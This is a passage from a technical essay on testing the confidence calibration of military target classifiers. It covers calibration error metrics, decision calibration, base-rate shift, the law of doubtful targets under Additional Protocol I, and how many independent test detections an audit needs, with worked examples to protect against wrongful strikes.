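ECE counts these two errors equally and gives little weight to the few detections at the top of the scale. Suppose a test has 10,000 detections, of which 100 score 0.99 but only 95 of those are right, and the other 9,900 are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004, which would pass any limit a contract is likely to set. A second classifier might be perfectly calibrated above 0.95 but off by 0.20 on the half of its detections that score between 0.3 and 0.7. Its ECE is 0.10, but it would cause no extra wrongful strikes. A buyer who chose by ECE would pick the first classifier, even though the second is better for this job. The tail error, with its cutoff at the engagement threshold, would rank them correctly.

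### Two mistakes that need two checks

A civilian object called military can lead to a wrongful strike. A military object called civilian leads to a missed target. Pooling the two can hide a serious problem, as in this invented test:

| Label | Detections | Score | Mistakes expected | Mistakes made | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 99 |
| Civilian | 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 1 |

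The classifier makes 60 mistakes, as its scores imply, so the calibration error with a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 is zero. But the expected loss was 1,040 and the actual loss is 4,960, because more of the mistakes than expected were on the label with the higher loss. Class-conditional calibration would reveal this cancellation between labels, which is worse here because one label's mistakes carry 99 times the loss of the other's.

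The two checks also need different data. A review of strikes can reveal civilian objects that the system classified as military, but it will never reveal a launcher that the system classified as a bus, because nobody fired at it. To count such errors, testers need the true identity of objects that the system passed over.

There is a further complication if the classifier has several military classes. The threshold applies to the probability that the object is a valid target of any kind, so the obvious approach is to add the tank score to the launcher score. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, warn that such a sum can be badly calibrated even when each class's score is calibrated separately. Their example is the probability that an image shows a cat or a dog. A military version, with ten vehicles in each row, might look like this:

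| Scores for tank, launcher, truck, bus | Tanks | Launchers | Trucks | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 20 vehicles with a tank score of 0.4, 8 are tanks, which matches the score, and the other classes also pass. But the vehicles in the first row have a combined military score of 0.8, and only 6 of the 10 are military. If a system acts on a combined score, the tester has to check that score. This is easy because "military or not" is a yes-or-no question. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum seek a guarantee for every possible group of classes, which is harder, and the data and computing time their method needs rise steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

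### Decision calibration

Researchers have tried to build the user's decision into the definition of calibration. Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021. Roughly, it requires that when someone uses the scores to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, their actual loss matches that expectation on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises". Perfect calibration also guarantees "no regrets", meaning that no other way of responding to the scores would have led to a lower average loss.

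For a system that strikes above one fixed threshold and holds fire below it, "no surprises" means that the mean score of detections above the threshold equals the share of them that are valid targets, and that the same is true of detections below it.

"No regrets" is more demanding. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.99 strikes 200 objects scored 0.991 and 1,800 scored 0.996. If 9 of the strikes are wrongful, as the scores predict, the commander gets no surprise. But if all 9 were among the 200 objects just above the threshold, only 95.5 percent of that group were valid targets. A threshold of 0.99 counts a wrongful strike as 99 times as bad as missing a valid target, so striking that group produced a loss of 891, while holding fire would have produced a loss of 191. A tester should therefore check calibration in a narrow band just above the threshold as well as across everything above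 it.

Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu proposed in 2024, puts a number on the regret. It compares the average cost of acting on the scores as given with the average cost of acting on corrected scores, and takes the largest difference over all cost ratios and all permitted corrections:

CDL = max [average cost using scores − average cost using corrected scores]

The excess cost is meaningful only if C_wrong and C_missed are on a common scale. If they are scaled to add up to 1, and only a share q of the objects struck at threshold t are valid targets, the excess cost is t − q per object. For a threshold of 0.99 and a true share of 0.95, the excess cost is 0.04 per object.

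This loss improves on ECE because it ignores errors that don't change a decision, but it is still an average. In the test with 10,000 detections, only 100 were above the threshold, so at this cost ratio the loss is 0.0004, as small as the ECE. In the commander's units, where a missed target counts as 1, the total loss over the test is equivalent to 400 missed targets. A buyer should ask for that total or for the loss per strike.

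### How much data an audit needs

In the theory, the number of labelled detections an audit needs depends on which corrections the auditor allows. Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite number is enough if any correction is allowed. Scores from a real network almost never repeat, so after any test an auditor could write a correction that lowers the scores of exactly those objects that turned out to be civilian. This correction would look perfect on the test but could be worthless on the next batch of images.

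Gopalan and colleagues prove that allowing only smooth corrections, which change similar scores by similar amounts, doesn't help either if the user's loss can jump at a threshold, as it does in the decision to strike. A smoothly corrected score can still rise and fall slightly around the threshold, and each dip below it turns some strikes into holds.

An audit is feasible when the permitted corrections keep detections in the same order. For a strike decision, such a correction amounts to moving the threshold, so the audit tests whether a different threshold would have done better. In general, the number of labelled detections needed depends on the VC dimension, d, which measures how many different patterns of strikes and holds the permitted corrections can produce. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, about d/ε² labelled detections are enough to measure the loss to within ε, and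 any audit needs at least on the order of √d. For order-preserving corrections, d is 1. Gopalan and colleagues also cover corrections that allow strikes in up to r separate bands of scores, for which d is 2r.

With d = 1, measuring the loss to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 detections. Detecting the 0.0004 loss described above would take over 6 million. The theorem also guarantees a correct verdict only two times in three, although repeating the audit and taking the majority verdict would improve those odds. These figures are for an audit that covers every cost ratio at once, which is more than most buyers need. A buyer who has fixed the threshold can test the detections above it directly, but a test may contain very few of them.

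Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues address the same trade-off in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025). They argue that ECE is useful for decisions but can't be estimated from data in many practical cases. The distance to calibration can be estimated, but a small distance doesn't ensure good decisions. For example, suppose 100 detections score 0.989 and all are valid targets, while another 100 score 0.991 and include two civilians. Changing every score to 0.99 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.001. Yet a system with a threshold of 0.99 would strike only the group that includes the civilians.

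Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, looks at intervals of scores, such as everything from 0.99 up, and finds the one with the largest total gap between scores and outcomes. That seems to suit an engagement threshold, but *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that the cutoff error protects users only against regret over order-preserving corrections. Extending the protection to all corrections means raising the error to a power of at most 2/3, and halving the uncertainty in estimates of the result takes about eight times the data instead of four. The paper offers another variant, SCDL, which can be estimated for any classifier and covers all corrections, provided the user responds to the scores as the paper prescribes. A weapon that simply compares the raw score with 0.99 may not meet that condition.

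An audit that fails a classifier can at least give a specific reason. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) defines the auditor's task as finding one pair of loss functions, one to choose the actions and one to evaluate them, for which the error is clearly too large. The pair doesn't have to be the worst case. For a weapon, the auditor could tell the vendor, "with the two kinds of error weighted 99 to 1, your scores lead to strikes with a higher loss than holding fire."

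### When targets are rarer than in the test

Suppose a vendor tests a classifier on a set in which half the objects are targets, and 90 percent of the objects with a target score of 0.90 are targets. The military then uses the classifier in a district where 1 object in 100 is a target. An object with a score of 0.90 there has about an 8 percent chance of being a target.

A confidence score that is calibrated on a test set can overstate the chance that an object is a target in places where targets are rarer. Suppose a test set had 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, and the classifier gave a score of 0.90 to 90 of the targets and 10 of the others. Of the 100 objects with that score, 90 were targets, so the score was calibrated there. The classifier gave it to 9 percent of targets and 1 percent of other objects. At the same rates, in a district with 100 targets and 9,900 other objects, 9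 targets and 99 other objects would score 0.90. Only 9 of those 108 objects, about 8 percent, would be targets.

The calculation is shorter with odds, meaning the probability of a target divided by the probability of anything else:

odds in the field = odds implied by the score × (field base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

A score of 0.90 implies odds of 9 to 1. The test set's base-rate odds were 1 and the district's are 1/99, so the odds in the field are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, a probability of 1/12. Other scores do better, though not by as much as one would hope:

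| Score, calibrated on a half-target test set | Share of targets where 1 in 10 is a target | Share of targets where 1 in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% |

A commander who set the threshold at 0.99 and trusted the vendor's calibration would be wrong about roughly half of the objects that scored exactly 0.99 in the second district. To keep treating a mistaken engagement as 99 times worse than a missed target, the commander would have to raise the threshold on the vendor's score to about 0.9999. The test set probably has too few detections scoring that high to show whether the score is reliable.

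The vendor hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The classifier was calibrated on the population it was tested on, and anyone who knows the base rates in the test and in the field can convert the scores without retraining the network. In a war, however, the field base rate is a guess, because it depends on where the sensor is pointing and changes when a unit moves. If the guess is ten times too high, the converted odds will also be ten times too high.

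The conversion also assumes that the targets and non-targets in the district resemble those in the test set. If the district is full of farm machinery and the test set's only non-targets were cars and trucks, the share of non-targets scoring 0.90 in the district could be well above or below 1 percent, and adjusting for the base rate would not correct the difference.

### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has rules for doubtful targets. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, quote two of them. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) concerns objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military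 action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Article 57(2) also requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective.

The treaty binds 174 states. The United States is not among them, but its Department of Defense's Law of War Manual now contains a similar presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, compares the old and new texts. The 2016 version stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". Since July 2023, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, describes this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

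None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for engagement, and nobody could derive one from their wording alone. The Manual allows an attack despite "some doubt" if the commander decides in good faith and takes feasible precautions. It lists factors that can affect the decision, including the time available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Legal scholar Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) collects phrases that armed forces have used, including "reasonable certainty" on a rules card for US troops in Iraq and "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes. Britain's manual refers to "substantial doubt".

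A classifier's label also does not establish that an object is a military objective. Article 52(2) defines a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use, and requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage. A correctly labelled truck may be carrying ammunition, and a tank may be an abandoned wreck. Even with perfect calibration, "tank, 0.99" gives only the probability that the object is a tank, which is part of what the commander has to decide.

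The duty to verify also adds a third choice, looking again before firing. Suppose another sensor could settle the question. At a score of exactly 0.99 and a 99-to-1 ratio, striking at once has an expected loss of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and so does holding fire. A second look is therefore worth taking, even though the score meets the threshold, if its own expected loss is less than 0.99, where 1 is the loss from letting one valid target go.

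A commander who sees "0.99" and has no reason to distrust it may well be acting in good faith on the available information, even if the true figure is 0.95. There could then be five times as many wrongful strikes as planned without any one decision being obviously unlawful. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, in another Articles of War commentary, ask whether commanders can be expected to know how to question the data that commercial suppliers give them. For automated defences against very fast threats, a third commentary in the series offers the provisional view that the duty of good faith extends to the people who procure, test and develop such systems. If that is right, it would be hard to defend fielding a threshold of 0.99 without having checked how often the classifier is correct when it reports 0.99.

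### Can a cost ratio stand in for legal judgment?

Many lawyers would reject the calculation at the start of this section. Schmitt and Schauss write their account of targeting as formulae, but they warn against treating these as "mechanical deterministic calculations" and decline to name a threshold. Voss thinks acceptable levels of doubt depend too heavily on the circumstances to be set before an operation, and that in practice nobody can put numbers on the things being weighed.

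Any fixed threshold implies a relative weight for wrongful strikes and missed targets, even if no one has discussed it. A system that puts forward every detection above 0.90 behaves as if a wrongful strike were 9 times as bad as a missed target. Leaving that ratio unstated makes it harder to challenge. Someone who finds 9 to 1 appalling has a good reason to change the threshold.

This reply works against fixed thresholds, but the lawyers have a point about judgment. In Schmitt's view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The formula can accommodate this by raising C_missed. With C_wrong at 99, an ordinary vehicle worth 1 needs a probability of 0.99, and a launcher worth 11 needs only 0.90. But a target worth 200 would need just 0.33, and the formula would then allow a strike on an object that is probably civilian. Schmitt and two co-authors argued in 2016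 that a person should be presumed civilian whenever most of the evidence points that way. On that reading, the law sets a minimum probability that applies regardless of military advantage, and the formula would need the same minimum.

If the threshold varies with the target's value, the classifier also has to be calibrated at more than one score. A vendor's evidence that scores are accurate at 0.99 doesn't establish that they are accurate at 0.90, where the same system might engage a launcher. The contract would have to specify the full range of thresholds that commanders may use, and testers would need enough detections in each part of that range.

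## Why small test sets with few rare targets cannot confirm calibration

Suppose a vendor tests a classifier on 40 images of a rare launcher, and it labels all 40 correctly. This result is consistent with a classifier that never makes a mistake, but also with one that gets about 7 percent of such images wrong, which would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of labelling all 40 correctly.

To find the exact limit, let e be the true error rate. If the images are independent, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of e that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

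(1 − e)⁴⁰ = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

If a classifier labels all 40 test images correctly, its error rate is at most 7.2 percent at a statistical confidence level of 95 percent. This is the smallest upper bound that 40 images can give, and one mistake would raise it to 11.3 percent. If the labels had an average score of 0.99, the vendor is claiming an error rate of 1 percent, but even a perfect test result is compatible with a rate seven times as high.

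A test on images of real launchers measures only how often the classifier recognizes them. Calibration concerns how often an object labelled "launcher" really is one, and trucks mislabelled as launchers lower that rate. To check the score, the tester therefore needs 40 detections labelled "launcher", whatever the objects turn out to be. The arithmetic is the same, and the counts below refer to detections grouped by label.

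### The rule of three

There is a shortcut for error-free tests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e, so the upper bound is about 3/n. For 40 images this gives 7.5 percent, close to the exact figure. Turning the exact formula around gives the number of error-free trials that a tester needs:

| To show an error rate below | Error-free trials needed |
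|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A commander who sets the engagement threshold at 0.99 would want at least the third row's 299 error-free trials on detections scored near that threshold. A single mistake raises the requirement to 473 trials.

A classifier that is right exactly 99 percent of the time would almost certainly fail the 299-trial test, because its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. To pass four times in five, it would need an error rate of about 0.07 percent, and a score of 0.99 would then be underconfident. A test can't reliably show that a perfectly calibrated classifier is at least as accurate as its score. The buyer therefore has to accept accuracy some margin below the score, and the size of that margin largely determines how many trials the test needs.

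### Telling 90 percent from 95 percent

Suppose the classifier gives a group of detections a score of 0.95, but only 90 percent of them are right. The tester wants a 5 percent chance at most of rejecting a classifier whose 0.95 is accurate, and an 80 percent chance of catching this one. Statisticians call the first figure the significance level and the second the power. The standard approximation for the number of detections is

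n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the claimed share correct and p₁ is the true share. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90,

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

This is slightly optimistic, because mistakes come in whole numbers. With exactly 150 detections, the tester would reject the claim at 13 or more mistakes, and the power would be 75 percent.

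The difference between the two shares matters most, because it is squared in the denominator:

| Claimed share correct | True share correct | Detections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | about 45 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | about 150 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | about 600 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | about 800 |

The last row is the most worrying for targeting because if detections scored 0.99 are correct only 98% of the time, there are twice as many wrongful strikes as the score implies. A tester needs about 800 detections at that score to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

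These numbers apply to one class, one band of scores and one set of conditions. A test that covers ten classes, three score bands and four conditions, such as open ground, forest, snow and camouflage nets, has 120 combinations. At 150 detections for each combination, it needs 18,000 detections. Of these, 1,800 must be of the launcher, and the vendor has 40 of those.

Running many tests also raises the chance of false alarms. At 5 percent significance, 120 tests of a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce about six. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates that ten independent tests have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With this correction for 120 tests, the formula requires about 385 detections per combination,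 or 46,000 in all.

A buyer can reduce these totals by testing only the combinations that matter, such as launchers scored near the engagement threshold. Pooling combinations also reduces the number of images needed, but it brings back the risk that errors in different groups cancel out.

### Why small samples inflate ECE

On a small test set, counting mistakes has too little statistical power to detect a poorly calibrated classifier, while expected calibration error (ECE) makes even a well-calibrated one look miscalibrated.

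Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier whose scores are all 0.9, and a bin that holds 20 of its detections. On average, two of the 20 are wrong, but the actual number varies:

| Mistakes in 20 | Chance | Gap in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 29% | 0 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 5 or more | 4% | 0.15 or more |

The bin shows a gap of zero less than a third of the time. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The average gap is 0.051, so the expected ECE is also 0.051, however many bins of 20 there are. If a contract sets a limit of 0.05, this classifier fails about half the time, even though its true calibration error is zero.

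More data helps only if it puts more detections in each bin, rather than adding more bins of 20. For a calibrated classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the confidence and m is the number of detections in the bin. The gap falls to about 0.017 with 200 detections per bin and about 0.005 with 2,000. Using fewer bins also puts more detections in each, but wide bins can hide real errors that cancel out.

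The size of the bias depends on the scores, so it can distort a comparison between vendors. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the usual estimate overstates calibration error by different amounts for different models. With 20 detections per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier that scores everything 0.99 has an expected ECE of 0.016, while one that scores everything 0.7 has an expected ECE of 0.080. A buyer comparing them on ECE would think the first was five times better calibrated.

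### Corrections and confidence intervals

The bias is easiest to remove from a squared version of ECE. In a bin of m detections with share correct y and mean score s, chance adds about y(1 − y)/(m − 1) to the squared gap, so the tester subtracts it:

Corrected squared gap = (y − s)² − y(1 − y)/(m − 1)

If 17 of 20 detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the squared gap is 0.0025. Subtracting the correction of 0.0067 leaves −0.0042. A negative result means the gap was smaller than chance alone would usually produce. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) points out that this kind of correction becomes large in small bins, and that meteorologists had already proposed the same estimator.

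Ordinary ECE has no such simple formula. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* treats the observed accuracy in each bin as the true accuracy, draws many random accuracies around it, measures how much chance inflates the ECE, and subtracts that amount. It calls this method a heuristic. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster, direct calculation.

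Both corrections fail in a case that is common for rare targets. Suppose a bin holds 20 detections, each scored 0.9, and all of them are right. Then y = 1, the estimated chance variation is zero, and the tester subtracts nothing from the gap of 0.10. A perfectly calibrated classifier would get all 20 right 12 percent of the time.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compares several estimators on data simulated from real image classifiers, so that the true error is known. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins, partly because equal-width binning puts most detections in the top bin. A "sweep" method, which uses as many bins as it can while the share of correct labels still rises from each bin to the next, performed best overall and helped most in small samples. It assumes that higher scores go with more correct labels, which a tester can't take for granted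 with decoys or unfamiliar vehicles.

A corrected number is still a single estimate, so the buyer should ask for an interval around it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) constructs one for the root-mean-square version of ECE. In simulations with 100 data points, the paper's 90 percent intervals contained the true error about 90 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that recomputes the error on random resamples of the test data, contained it too rarely when the true error was small.

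The method used to compute the confidence interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues estimate a calibration error of 4.5 percent for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval runs from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues' own interval runs from 0 to 8.3 percent, so the model may be perfectly calibrated or off by as much as 8 percentage points. Their interval for one recalibrated network, tested on 10,000 images from a standard set of everyday photographs, was far narrower, from 4.3 to 6.0 percent.

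Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval for a model's calibration error includes zero, the provider can argue that the model is "indistinguishable from being calibrated" on the given data. This is true, but a buyer shouldn't accept it as evidence of calibration, because small tests give wide intervals that easily include zero. The upper end of the interval is more useful because it limits how bad the calibration could be.

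### The resampling test

Another approach is to ask whether a calibrated classifier could plausibly have produced the observed ECE. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed such a test in 2019, and Silva Filho and colleagues set out the procedure. For the winning label's score, it works like this:

1. Calculate the ECE of the real test results.
2. Keep every score as it is, but discard the record of which labels were right.
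3. For each detection, draw a new outcome at random, using the score as the chance of "right". A detection scored 0.9 comes out right 90 percent of the time.
4. Calculate the ECE of these invented results. The classifier is calibrated in this invented world by construction, so any error is due to chance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 1,000 times.
6. Find the share of invented ECEs that exceed the real one. This is the p-value. If it is below 0.05, reject the claim that the classifier is calibrated.

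The test accounts for the bias of ECE because the invented results have the same bias as the real ones. The 20 vehicles used earlier to illustrate ECE give no evidence of miscalibration on this measure, even though their ECE of 0.121 with equal-count bins seems high. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same scores would have an average ECE of about 0.14, and a little over half of the invented ECEs would exceed 0.121.

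In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues with 30 instances and three classes, the class-wise ECE is 0.179 and the p-value is about 0.016, so the test rejects calibration. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts in each bin, gives a p-value of 0.0003 on the same data. They caution against relying on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for a sample this small, because in experiments its power was satisfactory only for samples of more than 400.

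The resampling method works with almost any measure of calibration, including those for the whole list of scores (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023, *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*). *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the tester also resamples the images before drawing new outcomes.

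*T-Cal* (2022) finds no clear relation between corrected ECE values and the results of a calibration test for networks trained on three standard image collections, so a low corrected ECE and a passed test are separate pieces of evidence.

### Why passing the test proves little

Both the resampling test and the ordinary test on a count of mistakes assume that the classifier is calibrated and reject that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. With 40 launcher detections scored 0.95, the tester expects two mistakes and rejects the claim of calibration at five or more. If only 90 percent of such labels are right, the classifier still passes 63 percent of the time. With only five detections, even a poorly calibrated classifier would often pass. This gives a vendor a reason to supply as few test images as possible.

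Guarantees about these tests usually concern false rejections. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers a test that, at any sample size, wrongly rejects a calibrated classifier no more often than the tester allows. The test is also guaranteed to detect any miscalibrated classifier, but only as the sample grows without limit. A small test therefore limits the vendor's risk of a false rejection without assuring the buyer that it would detect miscalibration.

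Even a large test can miss mild calibration errors. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports a simulation in which some miscalibrated models went undetected in samples of 50,000. Those models estimated averages rather than labelling images, but the logic of the test is the same.

Very large tests, by contrast, reject every real classifier for errors too small to matter. Valentin proposes a tolerance, along with a one-sided version that rejects only overconfidence. Valentin's examples are weather forecasts and robot positions, but the same counting works for labels. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a score of 0.95, the tester rejects only if the results would be surprising for a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time. That is sensible with 50,000 detections, but with 40, a classifier can make up to seven mistakes and still satisfy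 a claim of 95 percent.

Valentin calls this an equivalence test, but the classifier still passes by default. When medical statisticians use an equivalence test to show that two drugs have the same effect, they start by assuming that the effects differ. A tester would likewise assume that the classifier is overconfident by at least the margin, which here means that no more than 90 percent of labels scored 0.95 are right. The classifier would pass only if the data made that assumption implausible. A full equivalence test also checks for underconfidence.

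For 40 detections scored 0.95, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Mistakes allowed | Passes if 95% are right | Passes if 90% are right | Passes if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume calibrated | 4 | 95% | 63% | 8% |
| Assume calibrated, with 0.05 tolerance | 7 | 99.9% | 96% | 44% |
| Assume overconfident by 0.05 | 0 | 13% | 1.5% | 0.01% |

The reversed rule protects the buyer, but it also fails a perfectly calibrated classifier 87 percent of the time. The vendor needs about 185 detections to give that classifier an 80 percent chance of passing. This is a fair objection to using the rule for rare targets, because that many detections may not be available. But the alternative is to field a classifier whose calibration nobody has shown, and the rule at least makes that explicit. It also gives the vendor of a well-calibrated classifier a reason to want a larger test, which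 would improve the chance of passing. A contract that uses the rule has to state how much calibration error is acceptable, because no test can prove that the error is exactly zero.

### Limits that apply to every method

Theorists have proved lower limits on how much data any calibration test needs, however clever its design. These limits leave out constants, so they show how quickly the need for data grows rather than the exact number of examples a given test requires.

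Hu and colleagues study the problem of distinguishing a perfectly calibrated classifier from one at least ε away from calibration, for yes-or-no questions such as "is this a launcher?" The smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test samples, so halving it takes four times the data. Several binned and smoothed versions of ECE need at least about 1/ε^2.5 samples instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 samples instead of 10,000.

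Rossellini and colleagues proposed cutoff calibration error because ordinary ECE often can't be estimated from data. An estimate from n detections is guaranteed, with 95 percent probability, to be within about 22.4/√n of the true value. For 40 detections that margin is 3.5, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The margin stays above 1 until n passes about 500, and it takes about 200,000 detections to bring it down to 0.05. The guarantee has to hold for every possible population, so actual estimates are probably much closer than this, but a buyer who wants that guarantee without further assumptions needs the larger number of detections.

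The number of test examples needed to check calibration across the whole list of scores grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that this holds even for the easier task of telling a perfectly calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated. If each extra class doubled the number of examples needed, ten more classes would multiply it by about 1,000. Checking each class separately avoids this growth but gives the weaker guarantee described earlier.

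Calibrating a classifier within subgroups can take more data than calibrating it overall. *Multicalibration* means calibration within each of a set of groups, such as every combination of terrain, season and sensor angle. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that building a predictor with an error of at most ε in every group takes about 1/ε³ samples, if the number of groups may grow as the permitted error shrinks. Overall calibration takes about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.05 requires 8,000 samples for multicalibration and 400 for overall calibration. With a small, fixed number of groups, the requirement stays near 1/ε². The theorem is about training a predictor and doesn't directly set the size of a test for a finished one, but it suggests that a vendor with little data will struggle to calibrate a classifier for many conditions at once.

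No amount of testing can show that each individual score is right. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2017) proves this for cases where the same input almost never appears twice. Each image has only one outcome, so a correct label scored 0.9 is compatible with a true probability of 0.9 or of 1. A score that is right for a group can still be wrong for every vehicle in it, as with the launchers in the open and under nets.

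### Why 500 frames are not 500 trials

All the calculations so far assume independent images. Military test data often break this assumption, because the cheapest way to get many images of a rare vehicle is to fly past one and record video. Consecutive frames show the launcher with the same paint and background, from almost the same angle. If the classifier recognizes it in one frame, it will probably recognize it in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

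Survey statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Effective number of trials = total frames / design effect

Here m is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames of the same vehicle. This correlation is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the classifier always gets all of a vehicle's frames right or all of them wrong. The formula follows because, when every pair of a vehicle's results has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent.

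Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the classifier labels all 500 frames correctly. The conclusion depends on how many vehicles there were:

| Test | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle, 500 frames | 250.5 | 2 | 78% |
| 20 vehicles, 25 frames each | 13 | 38 | 7.5% |
| 100 vehicles, 5 frames each | 3 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 500 vehicles, 1 frame each | 1 | 500 | 0.6% |

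A vendor who treats the first test as 500 independent trials would report an error rate below 0.6 percent, but the data only support an upper bound of 78 percent. Recording for longer doesn't solve this, because the effective number of trials for one vehicle can never exceed 1/ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.1, one vehicle provides at most ten effective trials.

These bounds are approximate because an effective number isn't a real count, and the tester also needs a value for ρ. A test with only one vehicle on one flight gives no information about ρ, because there is nothing to compare the vehicle with, and nor does a test without mistakes. The cautious choice is to count each vehicle on each flight as one trial. Even that may overstate the number of independent trials if the same launcher appears on every flight, or if all the flights took place on one range in the same week.

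Correlated frames also make the calibration tests unreliable. The resampling test draws each outcome independently, so it underestimates how much results vary by chance and rejects calibrated classifiers too often. The reversed test can make the more dangerous error of passing an overconfident classifier, for example when 500 near-identical frames show one launcher that happened to be easy to classify.

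In a report for the US Department of Defense, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that a small sample makes a test result fluctuate, while a narrow sample biases it in an unknown direction. Adding images of the same kind reduces the fluctuation but not the bias, so a large but narrow test can give a precise but wrong answer. The laboratory advises testers to vary the target, the sensor and the environment, but acknowledges that some programs have considered the cost prohibitive.

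### What a small test can do

A few dozen independent detections are enough to expose gross overconfidence. With 40 detections scored 0.95 and a limit of four mistakes, the chance of catching an overconfident classifier rises quickly with the size of the error:

| True share correct | Chance that the test rejects the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 37% |
| 0.85 | 74% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% |

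Even ten detections can be enough to show that a classifier is overconfident at its highest scores. If a classifier labels ten vehicles as launchers, each with a score of 0.99, three of the labels could be wrong. A calibrated classifier would make three or more errors in only about one in 9,000 such tests, and two or more in fewer than one in 200.

A small test can also support a modest claim. If all 40 labels in a test are correct, the tester can conclude, at the 95 percent level, that at least 92.8 percent of such labels are right. If their scores were all 0.90, those scores are not too high on average under the test conditions. But a classifier calibrated at 0.90 would rarely get all 40 right, so the tester can usually reach this conclusion only when the classifier is underconfident. If the scores were all 0.99, the classifier could still be overconfident by about 6 percentage points,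 and the tester would need more launchers or other evidence, such as simulated images, to rule that out.

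## Laboratory experiments on overconfidence and dataset shift

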